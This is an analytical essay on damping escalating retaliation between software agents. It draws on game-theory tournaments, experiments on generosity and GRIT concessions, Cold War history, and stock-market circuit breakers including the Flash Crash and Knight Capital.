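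Tournaments with noise mostly favour forgiveness. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a tournament held to find strategies that cope with noise better than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners were quite effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tournament run by Donninger in which each move had a 10 percent chance of changing. Tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21, behind a program that retaliated only after two defections in a row. Two programs that estimated how much an opponent responded to their moves also beat it, so paying attention to the opponent's record can help as well as generosity.

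A recent result counts against forgiveness. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code for the tournament's 63 entries and reran them with 1 percent noise. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves. The winner cooperated in 61 percent, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70 percent and lost its lead. Being somewhat less cooperative than the others was an advantage in that field.

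Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have added ways to correct errors if they had expected noise. Otto Borufsen's program, which already had such a mechanism, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It normally behaved much like tit-for-tat, but it could break out of alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checked whether the opponent seemed random or highly hostile, and if so, it switched to defecting. An agent with this kind of rule saves forgiveness for exchanges that look like feuds, so it may lose less than one that forgives attacks at random. The check on the opponent's record is essential because an attacker that strikes every other round can look much like a partner caught in a feud.

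### Experiments with people

The simulations don't show whether real opponents respond to generosity. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, tested this with a game in which two players each decided how many of their ten coins to give to the other. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a full guilder to the other player, so the pair earned the most if both gave everything, but each player could earn more by giving less.

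The analysis covered 184 people, who each played 53 rounds against a computer they believed was another person. One version of the computer gave as many coins as it had just received, and the other gave one more, up to the maximum of ten. Both started by giving six. In the noisy conditions, the experimenters removed two coins from an intended gift in every sixth round. Participants knew that such changes could happen, but only the giver learned when one had.

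| Where the noise fell | Average gift to a matching partner | Average gift to a partner that gave one more |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| Both players' gifts | 5.15 | 6.81 |
| The participant's gifts | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| The partner's gifts | 4.60 | 6.30 |

Noise sharply reduced what people gave to a matching partner but did not reliably change what they gave to a generous one. The difference between the two strategies appeared by the third block of six rounds, after only two errors. Without noise, people gave slightly more to the matching partner, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

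The generous partner earned about as much as the matching partner, averaging 7.97 guilders a round across all conditions compared with 7.86. Participants earned more with the generous partner, which raised the pair's joint earnings from 15.58 to 16.77 guilders. Noise made people judge the matching partner more harshly but hardly changed their opinion of the generous one. Van Lange and colleagues suggest that an extra coin in each round built enough trust for people to overlook occasional bad rounds.

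The generous partner did not elicit more cooperation than the matching one in an earlier experiment by the same team, where some errors made gifts larger and others made them smaller. The harm in these games was also mild, and a stingy gift probably provokes less anger than a deleted file. Nor did the games test what would happen if a participant set out to exploit the computer.

Later studies support the main finding. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) compared generous, matching and stingy partners in a new parcel-delivery game, and generosity again limited the damage noise did to cooperation and trust. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes changed their moves. When the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many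 tried to return to cooperation after punishing a defection.

### Five damping rules compared

Many hostile acts vary in severity, which lets an agent hold back in ways other than skipping a reply. Suppose two agents each tend to return 1.2 times the damage they receive, so the loop gain is 1.44, and an accident does 10 units of damage. The table shows what happens if both agents adopt the same damping rule and do no other damage.

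| Damping rule | Successive blows, in units of damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 … | Grows without limit |
| Return half the usual amount | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 … | Dies out after 25 units in total |
| Skip half of replies at random | 10, then 12 half the time, then 14.4 a quarter of the time … | Dies out after 25 units on average |
| Ignore acts below 5 units | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 … | Grows without limit |
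| Cap replies at 20 units | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20, 20 … | Continues forever at 20 units a blow |
| Wait an hour before each reply | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 … | Grows without limit, one blow an hour |

Returning a fraction and skipping replies both reduce the average reply ratio to 0.6 and the loop gain to 0.36. They also deter equally well if the attacker cares only about its average loss. They differ mainly in how much the outcome varies. Under random skipping, half of all accidents lead to no retaliation, but one in 32 leads to at least five replies, and the fifth does about 25 units of damage. A fixed fraction is steadier and easier to explain to the agent's owner, but only skipping works for all-or-nothing acts.

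Ignoring small acts prevents quarrels over small accidents, but larger accidents still escalate if each reply is bigger than the last. It is more useful with a reply ratio below one. If both agents reply at 0.8, ignoring anything below 5 units reduces the total damage from the 10-unit accident from 50 units to about 34. However, an attacker who learns the threshold can repeatedly do 4.9 units of damage without drawing a reply. To prevent this, the agent has to add up small acts by the same opponent and reply when the total gets too large.

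The partner that gave one extra coin used a related rule, which takes a fixed amount off every grievance. If two agents would otherwise match each attack, taking one unit off each reply ends the 10-unit feud after nine replies. If they would otherwise reply with 1.2 times the force of each attack, the same deduction shrinks disputes that start below 5 units, but larger ones still grow.

A cap limits how far retaliation can escalate, even if only one side adopts it. If one agent never does more than 20 units of damage in a reply and the other always returns 1.2 times what it receives, the exchange settles at 20 units one way and 24 the other. Neither agent has a reason to stop, though, so the total damage can still be very large after a hundred exchanges. A cap also weakens deterrence against large attacks. An attacker that gains 0.6 units for each unit of damage it does would come out ahead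 on any attack above about 33 units, because the victim would do only 20 units in return.

Waiting before each reply does not change the size of the replies. In the undamped exchange, the 26th reply is the first to exceed 1,000 units of damage. It arrives after about 26 minutes if the agents reply within a minute, and after 26 hours if each waits an hour.

A sensible design would probably combine these rules. A lower average reply ratio makes a feud die out, a cap limits the damage if the operator has misjudged the ratio, and a delay gives someone time to investigate.

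### A rival that knows the rule

Rivals can't profit from an agent's forgiveness as long as q is below the limit. The limit is based on an opponent that knows the forgiveness rate and cares only about its own score. Below it, such an opponent earns less by attacking than by cooperating, even if it knows that, for example, one attack in five will go unanswered. Passing off an attack as an accident doesn't help the opponent, because the rule ignores excuses.

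*Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* analyzes mathematically how a similar opponent should play against a player that copies its last move with a fixed probability. The analysis covers games in which the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same total as the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. An opponent that understands the player's strategy and knows it cannot influence that strategy should always cooperate if the copying probability is above a threshold, and otherwise always defect. The usual payoffs do not meet this condition, so alternating defection also matters for them.

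Rivals can exploit an agent if they can predict when it will forgive. A program that waited for two defections before retaliating would have won Axelrod's first tournament, according to Discover, but it finished 24th in the second, where other entries exploited it by defecting every other round. For this reason, Sigmund argues that forgiveness should be random rather than follow a regular pattern. An AI agent could publish how often it forgives but keep secret the random draws that decide when. This protection fails if a rival can predict the draws or run an exact copy of the agent to see which attacks it will forgive.

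The limit offers less protection against a rival that wants to beat its opponent rather than earn as much as possible. Against an agent with q = 0.2, a rival that defects every other round averages 2.8 points, and the agent averages 2.3. Compared with steady cooperation, the rival loses 0.2 points a round and the agent loses 0.7. A company trying to drive a competitor out of business might accept that trade-off. Strict tit-for-tat would hold both sides to 2.5, so generosity is a real disadvantage here. Van Lange and colleagues likewise warn that people will exploit generosity where competitive motives prevail.

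### Where the limit fails

The highest safe rate of forgiveness depends on payoffs that an operator may not know. If the score for defecting alone rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and at 6 it is zero. An agent that starts handling more valuable data could therefore become too forgiving without any change to its rule.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) includes a much more extreme game. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns 0, but a lone defector gains 41 while its victim loses 40. Molander's formula limits forgiveness to 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. With 1 percent errors, two players who forgive at that rate average about 0.77 points a round, compared with 0.5 for strict tit-for-tat, so forgiveness recovers only about half of the points lost to errors. A constant defector would earn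 almost 14 points a round against a player who forgave at the usual rate of 1/3.

Short encounters also lower the limit on q, the probability of forgiving an attack. If another round follows with probability w, retaliation in that round lowers an opponent's payoff by only 3w(1 − q) on average. With the usual payoffs, q can be no higher than 1 − 2/(3w). That limit is about 0.26 when w is 0.9 and 0.11 when w is 0.75. It reaches zero when w is two thirds, where strict matching also stops deterring attacks.

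Very frequent errors are another problem. At a 10 percent error rate, two players with q = 1/3 still average 2.74 points. As the rate approaches one half, moves carry almost no information about intentions, and the best response is to defect. Van Lange and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Kollock in which giving slightly less than one received worked better once errors occurred at least every other round. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a general trade-off under imperfect information, in which making a strategy more cooperative also makes it easier to exploit.

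The two-player calculation also leaves out agents that carry hostility from one relationship into another. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) placed one constant defector among 24 tit-for-tat players on a five-by-five grid. Before each interaction, a player's attitude towards its previous partner had a 50 percent chance of replacing its attitude towards the current one. Defection eventually spread to the whole group. When the 24 players instead forgave one defection in three, the damage stayed near the defector.

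However, as spillover increases, the group can forgive a smaller share of defections before a defector comes out ahead. This limit is also lower when each player has more partners. In a group of 16 that forgave a third of defections, the cooperators stayed ahead of a single defector at spillover rates up to 85 percent when each player had two neighbours, but only up to 41 percent when everyone dealt with everyone else. An agent that often mistakes one partner for another would do better to keep separate records than to rely on forgiveness.

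All of these calculations assume that both sides survive to play another round. An agent that destroys a rival's only copy of its data may face no retaliation, and later cooperation cannot make up the victim's loss. A low forgiveness rate does not solve this, because even certain retaliation comes after the damage. The operator has to rely on backups and restricted permissions against such attacks, and keep forgiveness for losses that the agent can survive.

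## The case for announced unilateral concessions

Forgiveness keeps an agent from adding to a quarrel, but it is a weak way to end one that is well under way. A rival can easily miss that its attack went unanswered, and if it does notice, it may assume a fault or suspect that something worse is coming. Osgood's *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) sets out a more open plan called GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Under GRIT, one side breaks the pattern by making announced concessions and inviting the other to do something similar.

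In the linear model, a single concession can reverse an escalating dispute. Suppose two agents each return 1.2 times the damage they receive, less one unit, so that only disputes above 5 units grow. A dispute at 6 units climbs to 6.2, 6.4, then 6.7. If one agent then limits a single attack to 4 units, the next replies are 3.8, 3.6, 3.3 and 2.9, and the dispute ends after eight replies, although neither agent has changed its rule. Osgood called his plan an arms race in reverse, which is literally true here because the multiplier that drove the escalation also speeds up the decline.

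This works only because each agent leaves one unit unanswered. If two agents return 1.2 times everything they receive, their disputes grow however small they start. If one of them cuts a 10-unit blow to 5, the next four replies are 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4, so the concession delays the escalation by only four rounds. Against such an opponent, concessions have to continue until it changes its rule, and Osgood did ask for a long series of them.

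Generous tit-for-tat also makes an occasional peaceful move during a feud, but at random and without explanation, so the other side cannot tell whether another will follow. A GRIT concession is announced with a reason and a date, and it can be made without waiting for an attack.

### Osgood's rules

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six rules from the 1962 book, while Osgood's *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983) lists ten. Sarah Bidgood, who studies nuclear nonproliferation, notes that his later versions put much more emphasis on protecting the conceding side in case the other defects.

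Four of the ten rules provide that protection. The conciliatory side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and enough conventional forces to give a graded response to a conventional one. Its concessions start small and grow if the other side responds in good faith with steps of a suitable size. Otherwise they stay about the same. They also vary in kind and place, which avoids weakening any one area too much and gives the opponent more ways to respond. Osgood would have started in the regions with the least tension and moved gradually towards those with the most.

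Another three rules concern how to get a response. The conciliatory side must make clear at the outset that its whole policy has changed, and then avoid threats, because Osgood thought that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility. It announces each concession publicly some time before carrying it out, so that the opponent is not shocked by the act and knows how to interpret it. The announcement invites a response without specifying one, because an exact request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies retaliation if the opponent refuses. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as making a concession voluntarily.

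The remaining rules are meant to prove sincerity. The conciliatory side carries out every announced concession on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything, and keeps going for a long time even without a response. It also chooses acts that the opponent can verify and is unlikely to misread, especially early on, when the risks are small. The 1962 list, unlike the later one, also includes a rule that the opponent should not be able to predict the field, place or time of a concession before it is announced.

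Accounts of GRIT differ on how to answer a fresh attack. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2023) describes Osgood's advice as a "measured response", large enough to show that the new policy is not weakness but small enough to allow further progress, which suggests a reply ratio somewhat below one. In a Macmillan psychology textbook, the conciliatory side answers hostility in kind, a ratio of exactly one. GRIT is compatible with either damping or matching because it relies on the concessions to de-escalate the exchange.

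### Laboratory tests

Most evidence on GRIT comes from people playing the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT program made a general statement of intent, announced specific choices and retaliated against some exploitation. A competitive program made deceptive announcements. A third program played tit-for-tat without messages, and a fourth cooperated half the time.

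Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the other three programs. The result for groups is relevant to agents that act for organisations, because earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it. GRIT may therefore start cooperation sooner without producing more of it in the long run.

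GRIT might have beaten the tit-for-tat program only because it sent messages and tit-for-tat did not. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. In the study, 80 people played a game described to them as an arms race, with six choices in each round instead of two. Their simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication helped, but it seems to have helped most when combined with concessions.

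*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) found that cooperation without an explanation did surprisingly badly. The study classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Their simulated opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT (which announces its concessions), tit-for-tat or constant cooperation for the next ten. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The competitors did so even though they thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did.

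Other experiments varied who has to take a risk first. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as the simulated player. Only those who chose afterwards could see whether the other player had kept its promise, and the rest had to trust it. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, compared two handwritten notes in a game with 48 people, one that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will" and one that began from "I will cooperate". The conditional note carries no risk for its sender, but two agents that both send it could wait for each other indefinitely. Only an unconditional promise satisfies Osgood's rule that a concession goes ahead whatever the other side does.

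In all of these games, a program played the conciliatory side. The games are good evidence that GRIT can draw cooperation from people, but weaker evidence that it benefits the player using it, because a player that keeps its promises loses points whenever someone exploits those promises.

### Retaliating less before making peace

One of the GRIT experiments tested under-reciprocation directly, and its results partly count against that approach. In Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner's *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (1976), 60 women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. At first, the participants threatened a 10-point penalty if the opponent did not cooperate. When a participant imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points (reply ratios of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2). The opponent then sent her a series of promises to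 cooperate, and kept them.

Lindskold and colleagues predicted that equal retaliation would make the promises more effective than smaller or larger retaliation. In the first block of promises, women who had received equal retaliation (10 points) did cooperate more than those who had received half as much (5 points) or twice as much (20 points).

The opponent that did not retaliate was not significantly less effective than the one that matched the penalty. This does not show that the two worked equally well, because an experiment with 60 women spread over four levels could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, if no retaliation is no worse than full retaliation, it is odd that half is worse. One possible reason is that people recognise an equal reply as fair and no reply as goodwill, while a half-sized reply still hurts and looks like neither.

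If that explanation is right, it is a reason to skip half of all replies rather than halve every reply, although both rules give the same loop gain. Skipping uses only full retaliation and none, which both did better here than the half-strength reply. However, the experiment did not test a mixture of the two, and an opponent that alternates between them might seem erratic.

The advantage of equal retaliation soon faded. Lindskold and colleagues presumed it faded because the opponent never retaliated when a participant exploited one of its promises. A fair first reply apparently made an impression that the opponent then failed to maintain. The GRIT program that Lindskold and Collins used two years later included some retaliation against exploitation.

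The experiment involved a single act of retaliation followed by unbroken conciliation, so it could not show whether smaller replies would have ended a longer feud. Its result counts against the idea that a smaller reply always leaves the other side better disposed. The loop-gain calculation does not depend on that idea, as long as the other side's reply ratio stays the same.

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. He concluded that general reciprocity usually wins an adversary's cooperation when one side also takes unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This is close to the textbook version of GRIT, in which a party normally matches its adversary's moves and uses concessions to end a feud.

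### The Cold War cases

The best-known real example began on 10 June 1963, some months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a speech at American University, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the announcement and, by Osgood's account, said he had halted production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within about six weeks. Each later announced cuts in military spending and nuclear material production, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe.

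The sequence resembles GRIT, but historians cannot easily show that GRIT caused it. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood points to two entries for it in the guide to Kennedy's papers. But the Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not hear of GRIT until long afterwards and said Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, so it was not wholly unilateral. And both governments had just come close to nuclear war, which was reason enough to want calmer relations.

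The exchange stalled that autumn. According to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, the Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, so Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process. Allies such as West Germany were objecting, and an election year was approaching.

Similar moves have failed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes President Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, which the Soviets rejected two weeks later. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same, and many hurried tests followed over the next seven months. Khrushchev broke the resulting moratorium in 1961 with a series of tests that, as the Hoover Institution notes, included the largest nuclear explosion ever. Both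 offers depended on the other side's agreement, so neither fully followed Osgood's rules, but the 1961 tests show how suddenly mutual restraint can end.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s are harder still to interpret. Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, examined whether they amounted to a GRIT strategy and helped to end the conflict, noting the rival explanations that Western strength forced the change or that the Soviet economy required it. Ralph (1999), in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War*, accepted that GRIT had played a role in ending the military confrontation, but objected that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. In his *Reply* (1999), Collins called Gorbachev's use of the strategy "perhaps unconscious". He added that the Reagan administration seemed intent on accepting the concessions without reciprocating,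 and believed that its own toughness had produced them.

That reaction is a serious problem for GRIT, because an opponent that attributes a concession to its own pressure has a reason to apply more. Osgood's announcements are supposed to prevent this, but the opponent may not believe them. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz made a broader objection in the 1960s, in *Unilateral Initiatives*. He argued that the strategy assumes an opponent willing and able to follow, and expects reasoned responses from officials who often act irrationally under stress. He also pointed out that some people benefit from a conflict, such as workers whose jobs depend on making weapons. Operators of software agents may likewise be content to let a feud continue if it hurts a competitor more than it hurts them.

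### A GRIT rule for a software agent

Suppose two delivery companies use agents to book loading docks, and after a dispute each agent has begun reserving slots it doesn't need to keep the other out. To start GRIT, one agent, with its operator's approval, sends a message saying that it intends to end the blocking. The message says that at nine on Monday the agent will release the two o'clock slot at dock 3 for five days, and that it would welcome any similar step. The agent keeps its permission to reserve slots and gives up none that its own deliveries need.

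The rival can confirm in the booking system that the agent has released the slots. It could not check a promise to stop giving its messages low priority, because it cannot see the agent's queue. Each announcement also needs a digital signature, or a third party could forge one and make the sender look dishonest. A rival that runs a fixed script won't read the announcement, so the agent would have to rely on the released slots alone. Language models can read it, but experiments are needed to find out whether such messages change what they do.

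A developer can have a separate program release the slot at the announced time, so that the model behind the agent cannot reverse the decision before then. The notice should probably be short, because the hurried tests of 1958 suggest that a coming truce can encourage both sides to do as much as possible before it starts. The agent also has to confirm that the slot opened. If a fault keeps it closed, the rival cannot distinguish the broken promise from deliberate deception.

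If the rival takes the slot and keeps blocking, the agent can retaliate in a limited way, such as blocking one more slot elsewhere, and still make its next concession on time. Osgood would have worried that this mixes threats with promises. The fading effect in the 1976 experiment suggests that never retaliating is a greater risk, at least with people.

A limit on losses takes more care than Osgood's rules suggest. Suppose each released slot costs the company up to $20 a day. If the agent releases one more slot every day, keeps them all open and gets no response, the total cost after n days is

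20(1 + 2 + … + n) = 10n(n + 1) dollars

If an agent opens one more slot to a rival each day, and each open slot costs it $20 a day, the total cost is $900 after nine days and $1,100 after ten. Osgood expected equal steps to keep the risk roughly constant, but they do so only if earlier concessions stop costing money. An announced end date ensures that they do. A slot that stays open for five days costs at most $100, so a $1,000 limit allows ten concessions. The end date also lets the agent take a slot back without appearing to punish the rival.

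Whether to offer a concession depends on how much the feud costs. If it costs the company $200 a day and would otherwise last another 30 days, ending it now would save $6,000. Risking $1,000 on a concession is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about one in six.

The limit must also cover concessions that follow a good response. Bidgood cites an objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that an opponent stays trustworthy as the stakes rise. If the first concession is worth $100 and each response doubles the next, the sixth is worth $3,200. A rival could reciprocate five times and then exploit the sixth concession. A cap that counts only unanswered concessions would not prevent this, because the rival answered the first five. If each concession is instead $100 larger than the last, the sixth is worth $600. The agent should also apply its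 limit to any larger step that the rival proposes, or it could lose control of the pace, a risk that worried Washington in 1963.

A rival that learns the rule may start feuds to collect the concessions. If the agent will concede up to $1,000 per feud, four feuds a year could cost it $4,000. The operator can prevent this by setting a single yearly limit for each rival and restoring it only after the rival has made concessions of its own.

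## The case for halting the exchange from outside

Matching, forgiveness and concessions all depend on someone giving the agent a good rule. An operator can misjudge what a rival gains by attacking, a fault can disable the rule, and the rival's operator may never have adopted one. Supporters of circuit breakers therefore want to give the power to halt retaliation to the venue where agents meet, such as a stock exchange, an online marketplace or a booking system.

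A venue can stop a feud without knowing either side's intentions or reply ratio. Suppose it blocks any act that would take the total damage in a dispute above 200 units, and an accident does 10 units. If both agents return 1.2 times the damage they receive, the accident and seven replies get through, for a total of about 165. If both return three times what they receive, only two replies get through, and the total is 130. The operator of a single agent would have to choose the agent's ratio much more carefully to limit the damage similarly.

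Stock markets have had brakes of this kind since 1988, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

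At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Tying sales to volume is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy.

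High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. All this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) singles out this loop between volume and selling as the cause of the crash.

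The program sold 9 contracts for every 100 traded, so its selling could sustain itself if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading (1/0.09) in the next minute. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

Terrence Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told a Senate committee that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points. This set off the exchange's automatic safeguard, which paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

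The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices climbed. So the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, although nobody can know whether they would have returned at those prices without it.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and a developer testing any one of their programs alone would probably have found nothing wrong. This is a good argument for putting a brake in the venue, where all the trading is visible at once.

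The rest of the afternoon shows why it matters which markets a halt covers. The five-second pause covered the futures, but individual shares traded elsewhere and kept falling. Many firms' own systems paused automatically, which was prudent for each firm, but together these pauses left few buyers and made the shares fall further. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

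### What carries over to retaliation

Neither the Flash Crash nor the loop between the two booksellers' pricing programs involved hostility. The traders in the crash wanted to limit their own risk. But retaliating agents could escalate in the same way, faster than a person can follow.

A pause is less likely to bring recovery in a feud between agents than in a market. A falling price attracts bargain hunters, whose buying pulls it back up once trading slows. Nothing similar counteracts the damage in a feud, and a delay does not change the loop gain, so the two agents would resume where they left off.

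To end a feud, a halt has to change what the agents will do when it lifts. The venue could delete pending replies and require both agents to treat earlier damage as settled. If the feud started by accident and neither agent does unprovoked damage, neither then has anything to retaliate for. Similarly, during a market-wide halt, the New York Stock Exchange cancels some waiting orders, accepts others, and reopens its own listed shares with an auction rather than resuming the old sequence of trades. A venue can't delete a grievance from an agent's memory, though, so it may also have to keep the two agents apart until their operators have looked at the dispute.

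Measurement is also harder. A brake needs a number to compare with its limit. Everyone can see a share price, and a booking system can count the slots an agent has blocked, but it is much less clear how to put a number on the damage from a deleted file.

### Limits in today's stock markets

American exchanges now pause or limit trading at several levels. The table combines the market-wide rules in the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) with the main price bands for single shares in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

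| Brake | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20%, at any time | All trading stops for the day |
| Large companies' shares above $3 | Quotes reach a band 5% from the recent average price | 15 seconds to move back, then a five-minute pause |
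| Other shares above $3 | Quotes reach a 10% band | The same |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | Quotes reach a 20% band | The same |

The bands for single shares follow the average price over the previous five minutes. If a large company's shares average $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the offers there before a pause begins. Shares hit a limit in this way 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, so traders cleared the offers in time in roughly nine cases out of ten. A venue for AI agents might copy this by blocking a damaging act for a few seconds and stopping the whole exchange only if the agent persists.

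When one market is halted, the markets linked to it need to be halted too. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, when CME pauses a futures contract, it also pauses the options on that contract and cancels certain standing quotes. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the futures resume, which gives traders time to enter new prices.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows exchanges to use a different rule for overnight trading, with price bands due to start on 6 December 2026. The bands are generally 20 percent on each side, and reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause. The exchange that lists a share can choose to halt trading in it, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. A five-minute pause at 3 a.m. might bring in no new traders, just as a short pause between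 two AI agents might bring in no one if their operators are asleep.

Limits also go out of date. The first market-wide halts, adopted after the crash of October 1987, were triggered by falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. Share prices rose so much that by July 1996 the same falls equalled only 4.5 and 7 percent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The SEC allowed the exchanges to raise the limits to 350 and 550 points, but the market hit both on 27 October 1997, and the industry considered the falls too small to justify halting trading. The next limits were percentages, starting at 10 percent. The fall in the Flash Crash was slightly smaller than that, so it did not trigger a market-wide halt, though it later became the main argument for having one. In 2012 the limits were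 lowered to their present levels.

It is hard to show that the halts calm traders. The 7 percent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had reduced volatility without doing harm. The SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but found the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was no earlier trading for comparison, and volatility normally falls as the day goes on. Volatility in some shares rose after trading resumed.

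### Knight Capital and the kill switch

A venue's circuit breaker may miss a fault inside one firm, so the firm also needs a kill switch, which cuts off a program's access to the market and usually cancels its waiting orders. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers with market access to set their own credit and capital limits and to block orders that would exceed them. There is no standard threshold like the 7 percent fall. Brokers must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

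Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched Power Peg back on.

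Power Peg was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the original. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg, which then no longer stopped when an order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight made net purchases of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million. A market-wide halt would have been little use, because the buying and selling largely offset each other.

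Knight had several chances to catch the error. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen displayed no limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

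Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, and made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had automatic shutdowns, but only for certain strategies of one trading group.

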